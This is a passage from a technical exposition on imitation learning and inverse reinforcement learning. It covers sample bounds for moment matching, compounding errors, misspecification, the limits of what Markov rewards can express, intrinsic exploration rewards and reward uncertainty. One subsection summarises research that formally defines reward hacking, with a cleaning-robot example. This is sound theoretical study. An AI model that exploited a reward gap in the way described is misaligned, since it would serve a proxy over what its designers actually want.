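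The final guarantee includes the estimation error twice. Let Δ be the largest estimation error, and suppose the learner minimises its largest gap from the estimated scores. The expert's policy is within Δ of the estimates, so a learner that could reproduce it gets at least that close. The estimates are also within Δ of the expert's true scores, so the learner's scores are within 2Δ of the true ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this and show that an entropy bonus of weight β adds at most β times the largest difference in entropy between two policies to this bound. Reducing β in proportion to 1/√n keeps the overall rate at 1/√n.

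In the numerical example, guaranteeing ε = 0.1 requires Δ = 0.05, which takes about 120,000 runs for 10 tests and 212,000 for 1,000. These figures assume the worst possible variation between runs. For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a bound whose main term depends on how much the expert's feature totals actually vary. If the expert and environment are deterministic and the start is fixed, one run gives every score exactly.

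For an infinite family, log k is infinite, but many of the tests are nearly the same. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* replaces the number of tests with the covering number, the smallest number of tests such that every test in the family is within a small distance ξ of one of them. If the family consists of all weighted sums of d features, with weight and feature vectors of length at most 1, about (1 + 2/ξ)^d tests cover it, so the logarithm grows in proportion to d. For d = 10 and ξ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 53, compared with 6.9 for a family of 1,000 tests.

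For neural networks, the number of adjustable parameters plays the same role. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that, for discriminators with p parameters, a sample of order p/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to estimate the largest gap to within ε.

Some families are too rich to estimate from any finite set of recordings. Suppose the states are continuous and the family includes every function with values between 0 and 1. One of these functions gives 1 to the state-action pairs in the recordings and 0 to all others. The recordings get the highest possible score on this test, but a new run by the same expert almost surely scores 0. A learner that memorised the recordings would therefore pass, even though one that reproduced the expert perfectly would fail.

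Limiting the tests to functions with slope at most 1, which gives the Wasserstein distance, doesn't remove the problem in high dimensions. Arora and colleagues consider a Gaussian in d dimensions, scaled so that the average squared length of a draw is 1. The Wasserstein distance between this Gaussian and a sample drawn from it stays above 1.1 unless the sample size is larger than any polynomial in d. In *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), the required sample size grows as 1/ε² for a fixed class of networks, but for the Wasserstein distance the exponent of 1/ε grows with the dimension.

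### When a larger family helps

A larger family can describe the true reward better, which reduces η, but it also increases the estimation error. Suppose a designer is choosing between 10 tests with η = 0.02 and 1,000 tests with η = 0.005, where ‖w‖₁ = 3 in both cases. The table shows the 95% confidence bound on the loss, 6Δ + 2η/(1−γ), for γ = 0.9.

| Demonstrations | 10 tests, η = 0.02 | 1,000 tests, η = 0.005 |
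|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 13,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The smaller family gives the better guarantee below about 13,000 demonstrations, and the larger family does above that. A designer rarely knows η, so they can't use this calculation to choose the family automatically. But it shows that adding a few plausible tests requires little extra data, whereas replacing a short list with a large neural network can raise the data requirement by orders of magnitude.

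Zhang and colleagues study the same trade-off for generative adversarial networks (GANs). They point out that most earlier arguments for GANs' discriminating power assumed a discriminator class of very high capacity, whereas practitioners use networks of limited size.

### What small discriminators miss

Because the sample size needed grows only with the logarithm of the family's size, a small family can be estimated from few samples, but a generator with few distinct outputs can also satisfy it. Arora and colleagues draw a sample of order p/ε² from a target distribution and consider a generator that only reproduces those points. With high probability, no discriminator with p parameters can detect a gap of more than ε between this generator and the target, even if the target has infinitely many possible outputs. Giving the discriminator more examples of the target doesn't help, because the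 limit comes from the discriminator's size. Arora and colleagues cite a follow-up study that found this lack of diversity in trained GANs.

Their theorem is about distributions, but a similar result holds for policies. For any k tests, some mixture of at most k + 1 deterministic policies has exactly the expert's scores. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, each deterministic policy produces only one run. So a learner with at most 1,001 different runs can exactly match the expert's scores on 1,000 tests, even if the expert randomises in many states and can produce billions of different runs.

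The missing variety does not lower the learner's performance on any reward that the tests cover. But if an engineer wants to train simulated drivers so that a self-driving car can practise in varied traffic, it defeats the purpose, and the test scores do not reveal the problem.

If the learner is restricted, a small gap under neural-network tests can imply a small Wasserstein distance. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* describes examples from later work where this holds, provided that some generator in the class can produce the target exactly. The tests then only have to separate the distributions that generators in the class can produce, just as tests in an MDP only have to separate possible occupancy measures.

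### Three kinds of moments and the horizon

So far the learner has compared total scores over whole runs. It must run its policy in the environment or a simulator to do this, because its actions determine which states it reaches. Swamy and colleagues compare this approach with two alternatives that judge actions by their later consequences. They use undiscounted runs of T steps, and in this part ε is an average gap per step instead of a gap in the total.

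The alternatives use Q-values. A policy's Q-value for an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. The expert's lead over the learner equals a sum of differences in Q-values between the two policies' actions, and we can calculate the sum in two ways:

- Go through the states in the expert's recordings and compare the actions there, using the learner's Q-values. Swamy and colleagues call these off-policy Q moments. The learner needs only the recordings.
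- Go through the states that the learner visits and compare the actions there, using the expert's Q-values. These are on-policy Q moments. The learner needs the environment and an expert who can say what they would do in any state that comes up.

The learner doesn't know the true Q-values, so the tests have to include every function that could give them. The table shows the largest possible loss, up to constant factors, with an example for T = 100 and ε = 0.001.

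| Moments | Access required | Largest loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Recordings and environment | εT | 0.1 |
| Off-policy Q | Recordings | εT² | 10 |
| On-policy Q | Environment and an expert who answers questions | εHT | 0.1 if H = 1, 10 if H = 100 |

Swamy and colleagues use the example of a cliff to explain the difference between the first two rows. One wrong action at the start sends the learner over the edge, where it loses 1 point at every remaining step. The expert never falls, so its recordings contain no states below the cliff. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the learner takes the wrong action with probability 0.1. Judged on the expert's states, it errs only at the first step, so the average gap is 0.1 / 100 = 0.001. When it acts for itself, it loses about 0.1 × 100 = 10 points on average. Reward moments include the time spent below the cliff, so an average gap of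 0.001 would require the learner to fall in only about one run in 1,000.

H in the last row measures recoverability. It bounds how much one action can change the expert's later total reward under any Q-function in the family. If the expert can return to the right state in one step after any mistake, H is 1 and querying the expert gives as good a guarantee as matching reward moments. On the cliff, recovery is impossible, so H is about T and the guarantee is no better than for off-policy moments.

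Matching rewards doesn't make mistakes on a cliff any less harmful. Suppose a learner walks along the edge for 100 steps, slips with probability 0.001 at each one, and loses one point per step after falling. By step t it has fallen with probability of about 0.001t, so it loses about 5 points on average over the run. This loss appears correctly in the reward moments as a gap of about 0.05 per step. To reduce the gap to 0.001, the learner has to slip about 50 times less often, and the required slip rate falls further as the run gets longer.

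Reward matching also makes the search harder, and its better guarantee is of little use if the learner can't find the policy that achieves it. With A actions at each of T steps, each leading to a new state, there are Aᵀ possible runs. A learner that judges its actions one state at a time compares only A × T options. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million runs but only 40 options.

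### Noisy scores and replay estimation

Swamy and colleagues assume that the learner knows the expert's moments exactly. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* shows what can go wrong when the learner has only N recorded runs.

Suppose the expert always presses a green button, which leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, and the run then stays in that state. By chance, 55 of 100 recorded runs end in the bad state. A learner that matches the recorded scores may sometimes press a red button, which the expert never pressed, to spend 55% of its time in the bad state too. This is because the tests penalise the wrong button at only one step but a mismatch in the state at every later step. Behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, would press green every time.

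If there are many possible states and some never appear in the recordings, cloning gives the policy no information about what to do in them. Reward matching still gives the policy an incentive to return to states that the expert visited.

Replay estimation combines the two methods:

1. Split the recordings in half and fit a cloned policy to the first half.
2. Mark the states in which the cloned policy reliably agrees with the expert.
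3. Run the cloned policy many times in a simulator, and use these runs to estimate the part of each score that comes from runs that have stayed in marked states so far.
4. Estimate the rest of each score from the second half of the recordings.
5. Match the combined estimates.

In the button example, the cloned policy presses green in every simulated run, so the estimated time in the bad state is close to 50% and the learner has no reason to press red.

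For a fixed number of states, the worst-case losses are of order T²/N for cloning, T/√N for reward matching and the smaller of T^(3/2)/N and T/√N for replay estimation, up to logarithmic factors. For T = 100, ignoring constants and the number of states, this gives:

| Recorded runs | Cloning | Reward matching | Replay estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
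| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Choosing the better of cloning and reward matching isn't enough to get the results in the last column. The paper constructs a problem with both difficulties, and both methods do badly on it. The improvement from replay estimation requires an accurate simulator. In large state spaces, the proof also requires that the learner can accurately recover the parameters of the expert's decision rule and that few states lie close to the boundary between two actions.

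### Behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss

The T² for cloning isn't unavoidable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study the version that maximises the likelihood of the recorded actions, which most people use in practice. They assume that the set Π of available policies contains the expert. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ,

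loss ≤ 8B log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where n is again the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of available policies and B is now the largest possible total reward of a run. If total rewards can reach T and |Π| is fixed, the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at some point during a run. They are in the same situation until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether we follow the learner or the expert. Expert recordings are therefore enough to control it. The loss is at most B times this probability, and maximum likelihood keeps the probability small because it fits the distribution over whole runs.

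This is consistent with the cliff example, where an average error of 0.001 per step allowed a 10% chance of disagreement over the run. The older analysis bounded the average error and multiplied by T to allow for such cases, whereas Foster and colleagues bound the chance of disagreement directly.

The size of Π explains most of the remaining conflict with the T²/N result. In the grid with 100 cells and four moves, there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies that always make the same move in the same cell, and the logarithm of this number is about 139. If the only reward is 1 point for finishing, then with 10,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.11, however long the runs are. If the policy can choose a different move for each cell at each of 100 steps, the logarithm is 100 times larger and the bound is about 11, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1 point. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation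 Learning via Replay Estimation* allows policies that change from step to step in this way.

Foster and colleagues also prove that for general policy classes, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than order T/n when rewards are collected at every step. This holds even if the learner can question the expert and the expert can recover from any mistake while losing at most 1 in total reward. Questioning the expert can still help when the policy has separate parameters for each step.

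An expert that acts randomly is harder to copy, and the bound gains a term of order √(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices of action affect its expected return. If the expert tosses a coin between two equally good moves, σ² is zero and the fast rate remains. If the choices do affect expected return, the loss falls only as 1/√n, and Foster and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable in general.

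The guarantee for cloning covers every reward with bounded returns but requires a policy class that contains the expert, whereas the guarantee for reward matching requires tests that cover the true reward. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a learner that steers slightly differently from a deterministic expert disagrees with it at almost every step, so a bound on the chance of disagreement gives no information. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result of Simchowitz and colleagues that, in such problems, the error of a broad class of offline methods can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Reward matching avoids this if the tests cover the true reward and the designer can estimate the scores.

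### Rates of order 1/n and what they measure

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in 2026 that inverse reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus can also reach a rate of 1/n. They measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over runs. This is the average, over the expert's runs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the run is under the expert than under the learner. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

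- The weight β on entropy is positive and stays fixed as n grows.
- The candidate rewards are weighted sums of d bounded features.
- Any change to the weights changes the resulting policy, so the data can identify them.
- The number of runs exceeds a threshold, which rises as β falls or as some direction of the weights becomes harder to identify.

A second version of the theorem removes the threshold but has larger constants.

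The rate comes from the curvature of the training loss, which is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at the best weights. Errors of order 1/√n in the estimated feature scores tilt the bowl slightly and move its lowest point by an amount of order 1/√n. Near the bottom, height grows with the square of the distance, so the extra loss is of order 1/n. Earlier analyses of inverse reinforcement learning didn't use this curvature and obtained only 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that when the environment is deterministic and the class contains the expert, no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate.

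The KL divergence falls as 1/n, but the learner's scores can approach the expert's more slowly, as 1/√n. Suppose the expert in the two-state example switches with probability 1/3 at every step, runs last 100 steps without discounting, and the only feature is the number of switches. The learner estimates the switching probability from n runs, or 100n choices. The KL divergence is then about 1/(2n) on average, and the typical error in the expected number of switches is √(100 × 1/3 × 2/3 / n). With 100 runs, these are 0.005 and 0.47. With 10,000 runs, the divergence is 100 times smaller, at 0.00005, but the error is only 10 times smaller, at 0.047.

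The KL guarantee is still useful if the designer doesn't know which rewards matter, because it also limits the loss on bounded rewards outside the class. If the true reward is covered, the earlier argument with 2Δ bounds the loss without requiring identifiable weights or a large enough n.

### When no available policy matches the expert

Most of these results assume that the learner could reproduce the expert's behaviour, but a robot with weaker motors or a blurrier camera than the demonstrator may be unable to. Suppose the largest gap between the best available policy's scores and the expert's is m. That policy is then within m + Δ of the estimated scores, so the policy closest to the estimates is within m + 2Δ of the expert's true scores. More demonstrations reduce Δ but not m. In the first numerical example, with m = 0.2 and Δ = 0.05, ε rises to 0.3 and the bound on the loss rises from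 0.7 to 1.3.

Adding tests becomes riskier in this situation. Suppose the expert crosses a gorge on a tightrope. The learner falls in 30% of its attempts on the rope, but it can also cross safely by a bridge. If the only test is whether it arrives, the learner takes the bridge and matches the expert. Now add a test for using the rope. A learner that takes the rope with probability q has a gap of 0.3q on arriving and 1 − q on using the rope. It minimizes the larger gap by making the two equal, at q ≈ 0.77, and so falls in about 23% of its runs. If only arrival matters, the extra test makes the learner much worse. The test would do no harm if the learner could walk the rope as well as the expert.

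*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) argues that a learner in this position has to interact with the environment, because it will make some mistakes whatever it does and can't tell from recordings alone which ones are serious. The paper proves that efficient methods that improve the policy by local search, instead of exploring the whole environment, avoid compounding errors under a structural condition called "reward-agnostic policy completeness". It also proves that searching from more states than the expert visited helps, including states that good policies available to the learner can reach. At the gorge, all of the expert's states are on the rope, so a search that starts only from them may never find the bridge. Other recorded data, such as earlier crossings by bridge, can supply the missing starting points.

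The size of the misspecification depends on how we measure it. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) considers a deterministic expert and a learner acting in an environment with different transitions. For each available policy, it computes the probability of deviating from the expert at least once during a run in each environment, and takes the larger of the two. The misspecification is the smallest such value among the available policies. This measure doesn't require knowing the reward, but it treats all deviations alike. A policy that deviates with an independent probability of 1% at each step does so at least once in 100 steps with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, but if the deviations are harmless, its gap on every relevant test may be close to zero.

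A guarantee based on likelihood fails completely if the expert sometimes takes an action to which every available policy gives probability zero, because the KL divergence is then infinite for all of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's softmax policies avoid this by giving every action a positive probability. Their theorem bounds the learner's divergence by a constant times the lowest achievable divergence, plus a term of order 1/n. But if that lowest divergence is large, the resulting bound on performance may be too weak to use. The gap on a family of bounded tests, by contrast, is always finite, and the designer can estimate it by running the trained policy and comparing its scores with those of the recordings.

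## Can one reward replace the whole family?

A single Markov reward can replace a test family if the policies that maximise the reward are exactly the acceptable ones. This is rarely possible, because the policies that maximise a reward and the policies that match a list of scores form sets with different shapes.

### Faces and slices

Scores are linear in the occupancy measure, so the optimal policies for a reward form a face of the polytope, such as a corner, an edge or a side. The policies that match a list of scores form a slice, which is the part of the polytope where a few linear equations hold. A slice can pass through the interior of the polytope, but the only face that does so is the whole polytope.

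In the two-state example, suppose the acceptable policies are those that make 2/3 of a switch. They form a line across the triangle of achievable scores, from "one-way" at (4/3, 2/3) to a mixture of "always stay" and "always switch" at (16/9, 2/3). No reward makes exactly these policies optimal, because the line passes through the triangle's interior, and a reward that makes an interior point optimal gives every policy the same score.

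Every face is also a slice, because a designer can require the highest achievable score on the reward. A designer can therefore use one test and a target value to specify any set of policies that they could specify by maximising a Markov reward, but the reverse isn't true.

If only one occupancy measure is optimal, it must be a corner, and the corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. A policy that has to randomise, such as one for keeping a security guard's patrol route unpredictable, is therefore never the unique optimum of a Markov reward. "One-way" lies on the edge between "always stay" and "switch once", so any reward that makes it optimal makes those two optimal too.

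With an entropy bonus of weight β, a random policy π that gives every action a positive probability is the unique optimum for the reward β log π(a|s). But the designer has to know π to write this reward, and has to keep the bonus at weight β. For instance, if π switches with probability 1/3, the best policy without the bonus always stays.

The designer can also combine the tests into one number, such as the negative of the largest gap between a policy's scores and the target scores. If some policy can match all the targets, this number is highest exactly for the policies that do. But it isn't the expected return of a Markov reward, because it is a nonlinear function of the scores.

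### Behaviour that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a designer can express three kinds of task with a Markov reward: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies and a partial ranking of runs. It proves that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express. The results cover deterministic policies in finite environments.

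In one of their examples, an agent chooses between actions 1 and 2 in each of two states, and the acceptable policies use each action in exactly one state. Suppose that every run passes through both states once, whatever the agent does. Write J(1,2) for the score of the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. For any Markov reward,

J(1,2) + J(2,1) = J(1,1) + J(2,2),

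because each side contains every possible choice once. If the two acceptable policies are optimal, the two unacceptable ones must be optimal too. In this version the occupancy measures form a square with the acceptable policies at opposite corners, and the only face that contains both corners is the whole square.

A single test with a target value can separate the two acceptable deterministic policies from all other deterministic policies, which no single reward can do here. The test requires the agent to take action 2 once on average. A policy that tosses a coin in both states also passes, although half of its runs repeat the same action.

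The same problem arises in more natural tasks. Abel and colleagues show that no Markov reward makes the four policies "always move left", "always move right", "always move up" and "always move down" better than every other policy in a grid. Sometimes a reward can score every acceptable policy above the unacceptable ones even though it can't make all the acceptable ones optimal. Suppose the only unacceptable policy is the one that uses action 2 in both states. The other three can't all be optimal unless it is too, but a reward of −1 for each use of action 2 gives them scores of 0, −1 and −1, and gives the unacceptable policy −2.

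To decide whether a suitable reward exists for a given set of policies, Abel and colleagues use linear programming:

1. List the "fringe", which contains every policy outside the set that differs from an acceptable policy in exactly one action.
2. Compute the expected discounted visits of the acceptable policies and the fringe policies.
3. Look for a reward that gives all acceptable policies the same score and every fringe policy a score at least ε lower, with ε as large as possible.
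4. If the largest ε is positive, return the reward. Otherwise, no suitable reward exists.

Checking the fringe is enough. If a policy outside the set but not on the fringe scored at least as high as the acceptable ones, we could change an acceptable policy one action at a time, without lowering its score, until it left the set. The first policy outside the set would be on the fringe, and it would violate the condition in step 3.

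The algorithm takes polynomial time if the reward can take any real values. Abel and colleagues ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The fraction of sets with a suitable reward fell as the policies in each set became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

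Changing the state avoids some of these failures. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple construction of a new state resolves one of the counterexamples. In the two-choice example, if the second state records the first choice, the designer can reward the agent for choosing a different action the second time.

Changing the formalism also helps with some tasks but not others. Subramani and colleagues give a ranking of policies that reward machines, temporal logic and nonlinear functions of a Markov score can all express, but Markov rewards can't, even with regularisation. When the policies and environment are deterministic, though, a temporal-logic formula can only divide policies into two groups, so it can't rank three policies from best to worst, while a Markov reward sometimes can.

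### A family of tests for exploration

Test families are also useful when there is no expert. A designer may want an agent to explore an unfamiliar environment before anyone knows what the information will be used for. Many methods train such an agent on an intrinsic reward, which it receives for its own experience, such as seeing something surprising. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask whether policies that maximise these rewards gather the most informative experience.

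Their tests are experiments, not rewards. An experiment consists of running some policy for a fixed number of steps and recording the actions and observations. The agent doesn't know which of several possible "worlds" it is in, where a world is one way the environment might respond to actions. A policy does well on a target experiment if someone could turn its record into a convincing imitation of the target's record, without knowing the world. For a record E and a target T, the error is

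δ(E, T) = inf_G sup_Q d_TV(G applied to E in world Q, T in world Q),

where G is a randomised rule for converting one record into the other and d_TV is the total variation distance. One policy is at least as good as another if, given enough time to collect its record, it can bring this error as close to zero as we like for every finite record of the other policy. If the reverse fails, the first policy strictly dominates the second. This is a one-sided criterion on an infinite family of tests.

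The main example is a machine with an alarm and a display. The alarm rings once, after an unknown delay, or never. The display shows digits and colours that follow a known random rule. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes. "Inspection" reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns the display off. "Play" keeps the display on but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

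An inspecting agent loses no information by giving up the display, because anyone with its record can simulate the display's output with coin tosses and copy the alarm observations. An agent that plays can't recover the inspection result. After any finite silence, its record is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never, so any rule for turning that record into an answer is wrong with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two cases. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1−s)/2, so always inspecting strictly dominates every other choice.

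Several well-known intrinsic rewards nevertheless favour play or only occasional inspection. Viteri and colleagues tested the table's last three rewards in separate small environments, where one action reveals an unknown bit.

| Intrinsic reward | What it pays for | What optimal policies do | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, over 64 steps or more | Rarely seen observations | Never inspect | 1/2 |
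| Shannon and Square, discounted | Observations that are hard to predict | Never inspect | 1/2 |
| Empowerment, discounted or long-run average | Influence over future observations | Never inspect | 1/2 |
| Maximum occupancy principle | Varied actions and next states | Read the bit with probability 1/3 | 1/3 |
| State-visitation entropy | Spreading visits over states | Never read the bit | 1/2 |
| DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") | Distinguishable skills and varied actions | Read the bit with probability at most 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/2 |

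The first three rewards increase with the display's variety or with control over it, although there is nothing to learn from the display. The errors can't be used to rank the methods because the environments are different. The results are for policies that maximise each reward exactly, in environments built to expose the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs in practice.

Rewards for changes in belief do better. With discounting, four such rewards all favour inspection. But some have a different problem. In another example, the agent can learn four unknown bits all at once, or only three of them, one at a time. The table gives the total undiscounted reward for each option, starting from equal probabilities for the 16 possibilities.

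| Reward for a change in beliefs | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (fall in entropy, in bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (sum of squared changes in probability) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger (sum of squared changes in the square roots) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute (sum of the sizes of the changes) | 1.88 | 3 |

The last two rewards favour learning less, because they sum the movement at each step, and several small steps can total more than one large one.

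Information gain can also fail. Without discounting, every policy in the alarm example eventually gains 2 bits, which is all the uncertainty in Viteri and colleagues' prior. An agent that never inspects will eventually hear any alarm that rings, and after a long silence it becomes nearly certain that the alarm will never ring. Its average uncertainty disappears, but its error in the worst world stays at 1/2. This gap between average and worst case can't arise when there are finitely many worlds and each has positive prior probability. Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain and the Brier reward both favour every strict improvement in exploration in that case.

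### One score for infinitely many tests

For any set of worlds, Viteri and colleagues construct a score that favours every strict improvement. They choose a list of target experiments T₁, T₂, … and write ℓⱼ(π) for the lowest error on Tⱼ that policy π approaches if it can collect data for as long as it likes. The score is

J_w(π) = 1 − Σⱼ wⱼ ℓⱼ(π),

where the weights wⱼ are all positive and add up to 1. A countable list is enough because there are finitely many possible records of any given length, and policies with rational action probabilities can approximate all the others.

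If π strictly dominates ρ, then π's error is no larger than ρ's on any target and is smaller on at least one. Every target has a positive weight, so π gets the higher score. Any policy that maximises the score is therefore undominated.

A single score can therefore be consistent with an ordering based on infinitely many tests, but it can't capture the ordering completely. When neither of two policies is at least as good as the other on every test, the score may still rank one higher, and which one depends on the weights. For example, suppose there are two unknown bits and the agent can read only one. If it reads the first with probability s, its errors on the two reading experiments are (1−s)/2 and s/2. No policy dominates any other, so the designer's weights determine which bit matters more.

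The score may also be impossible to calculate. Viteri and colleagues give an example with two computable worlds in which no algorithm can evaluate it accurately for every computable policy. They also tested finite versions of the score on 22 small sets of worlds, comparing policies chosen to minimise the average error on 128 three-step targets with policies chosen by the Brier reward. The first group had a smaller worst error on four-step targets in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. This is weak evidence for the score, because they designed the presentation and controls after inspecting these cases. In an earlier benchmark with criteria fixed in advance, their approach never beat the Brier reward.

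### When one of many rewards is the right one

A family of rewards can also represent uncertainty about a single objective. The designer believes that the policy should maximise one of the rewards but doesn't know which.

The feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal, is one such family. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study how to use this set when the learner must act in a new environment. Although all these rewards explain the demonstrations, the optimal behaviour in the new environment may differ from one reward to another.

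Candidates can also come from a reward that somebody wrote. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a designed reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. If w̃ is the designed weight vector and φ̃ lists the feature scores of the behaviour it produces in the training environment, the probability of a true weight vector w is

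P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃)/Z(w).

Here β measures how good the designer is at designing rewards. Z(w) corrects for weight vectors that would give high scores whatever reward the designer had written.

In the "Lavaland" experiments, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, in a training map without lava. The weight on lava doesn't affect behaviour in that map, so the formula leaves it uncertain. A robot that takes the designed reward literally may drive through lava in the test map. A robot that plans cautiously over the candidate rewards avoids lava in the simple versions, which have a separate feature for it. In harder versions, the robot works from 50-dimensional observations with no such feature. The cautious robot still does well when the reward is linear in the raw observations, but all methods do worse when a classifier first labels each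 square as dirt, grass or target.

Prasad and colleagues narrow the candidate rewards with a second condition, besides requiring the new policy's score to stay close to the clinicians'. The reward must lead to a policy they can evaluate reliably from past records, meaning that the lower confidence bound on the policy's score isn't far below the estimate. They call a reward that meets both conditions "admissible" and look for the admissible reward closest to the one the designer proposed.

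They applied this to 6,883 intensive-care admissions, with penalties for long ventilation, for putting a patient back on the ventilator, and for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. A reward that penalised only long ventilation led to a policy with an effective sample size of 2.0, meaning that the records provided about as much evidence about it as two relevant cases would. The search changed the weights from (1, 0, 0) to (0.82, 0.13, 0.05) and raised the effective sample size to 13.3. This makes the policy easier to evaluate but doesn't show that patients would do better. The admissible rewards also favoured keeping patients on ventilators, as the clinicians did, so they may preserve the clinicians' excessive caution.

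### Why one candidate is a poor substitute for another

A simple approach is to pick any candidate reward and maximise it. This works if that reward happens to be the right one, but Lazzati and Metelli cite experiments in which it often generalised badly.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example of how much can go wrong. Alice tells her assistant that she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she usually chose cheap ones. Her words suggest a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, whereas her past choices suggest −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The table gives the resulting scores for four flights.

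| Flight | Reward from her words | Reward from her choices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| 2 dollars, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| 6 dollars, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| 9 dollars, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

If the assistant maximises one reward but the other is correct, it loses 64 points compared with the best flight. The two-dollar flight isn't the best under either reward, but choosing it loses the assistant at most 29 points.

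Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that some conflict between rewards is almost unavoidable. They call two rewards "hackable" if switching from one policy to another can raise the score on one reward while lowering it on the other. They prove that, over all randomised policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

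We can see why from the polytope. We remove the shaping part of each reward, so that r₁ and r₂ point along directions in which occupancy measures can change, and scale both to length 1. If they are different, moving an occupancy measure by δ = r₁ − r₂ raises the first score by 1 − r₁·r₂ and lowers the second by the same amount. If every state is reachable, the occupancy measure of a fully random policy can move a small distance in any of these directions, so a conflicting pair of policies always exists.

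The result depends on allowing every randomised policy. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. No two deterministic policies conflict, because a policy that cleans more of the counted rooms never cleans fewer rooms in total. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite. Randomisation creates a conflict even when the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the robot's and the owner's rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9 on the robot's reward but 1.9 on the owner's.

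However, hackability doesn't measure how much an agent would lose. In the two-state example, let one reward be time in state 1 and the other be time in state 1 plus 0.1 for each switch. This pair is hackable, because a change of policy can add 0.01 units of time in state 1 and remove 0.2 switches, which raises the first score by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01. But "always stay" is optimal for both, so an agent that fully maximised either reward would lose nothing on the other. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are perhaps best used as aids to training rather than as specifications to optimise, but they acknowledge that their strict definition weakens this conclusion.

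### Averaging the candidates

If the designer wants the smallest average loss over the candidates, one reward can replace the whole family. Let w(r) be the probability of candidate r, and let J\*(r) be the highest achievable score on it. The average loss of a policy π is

Σ_r w(r)[J\*(r) − J_r(π)] = Σ_r w(r)J\*(r) − J_{r̄}(π), where r̄ = Σ_r w(r) r.

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, so minimising the average loss means maximising the score on the mean reward r̄, which ordinary reinforcement learning can do. With equal probabilities, Alice's mean reward is −5 per dollar and −5 per hour, and the two-dollar flight is best.

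The result depends on the probabilities assigned to the rewards, which are hard to choose without further knowledge. Multiplying a reward by any positive number leaves the same policies optimal, so the feasible set is unbounded and has no uniform distribution. A common choice is to make all rewards between −1 and 1 equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can make some policies more likely than others before any demonstration is seen. They instead limit the values and the differences between actions that a reward produces, which gives every deterministic policy the same weight in the original environment.

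This choice gives simple formulas for the mean reward, or "centroid". For an optimal, deterministic expert, the centroid is equivalent to a reward of 1 for copying the expert in a visited state and 0 for any other action there. For an expert who also values entropy, it is log π_E(a|s), which is the reward from the start of this section with β = 1. The learner can estimate these centroids from recordings alone, without knowing the transition rule.

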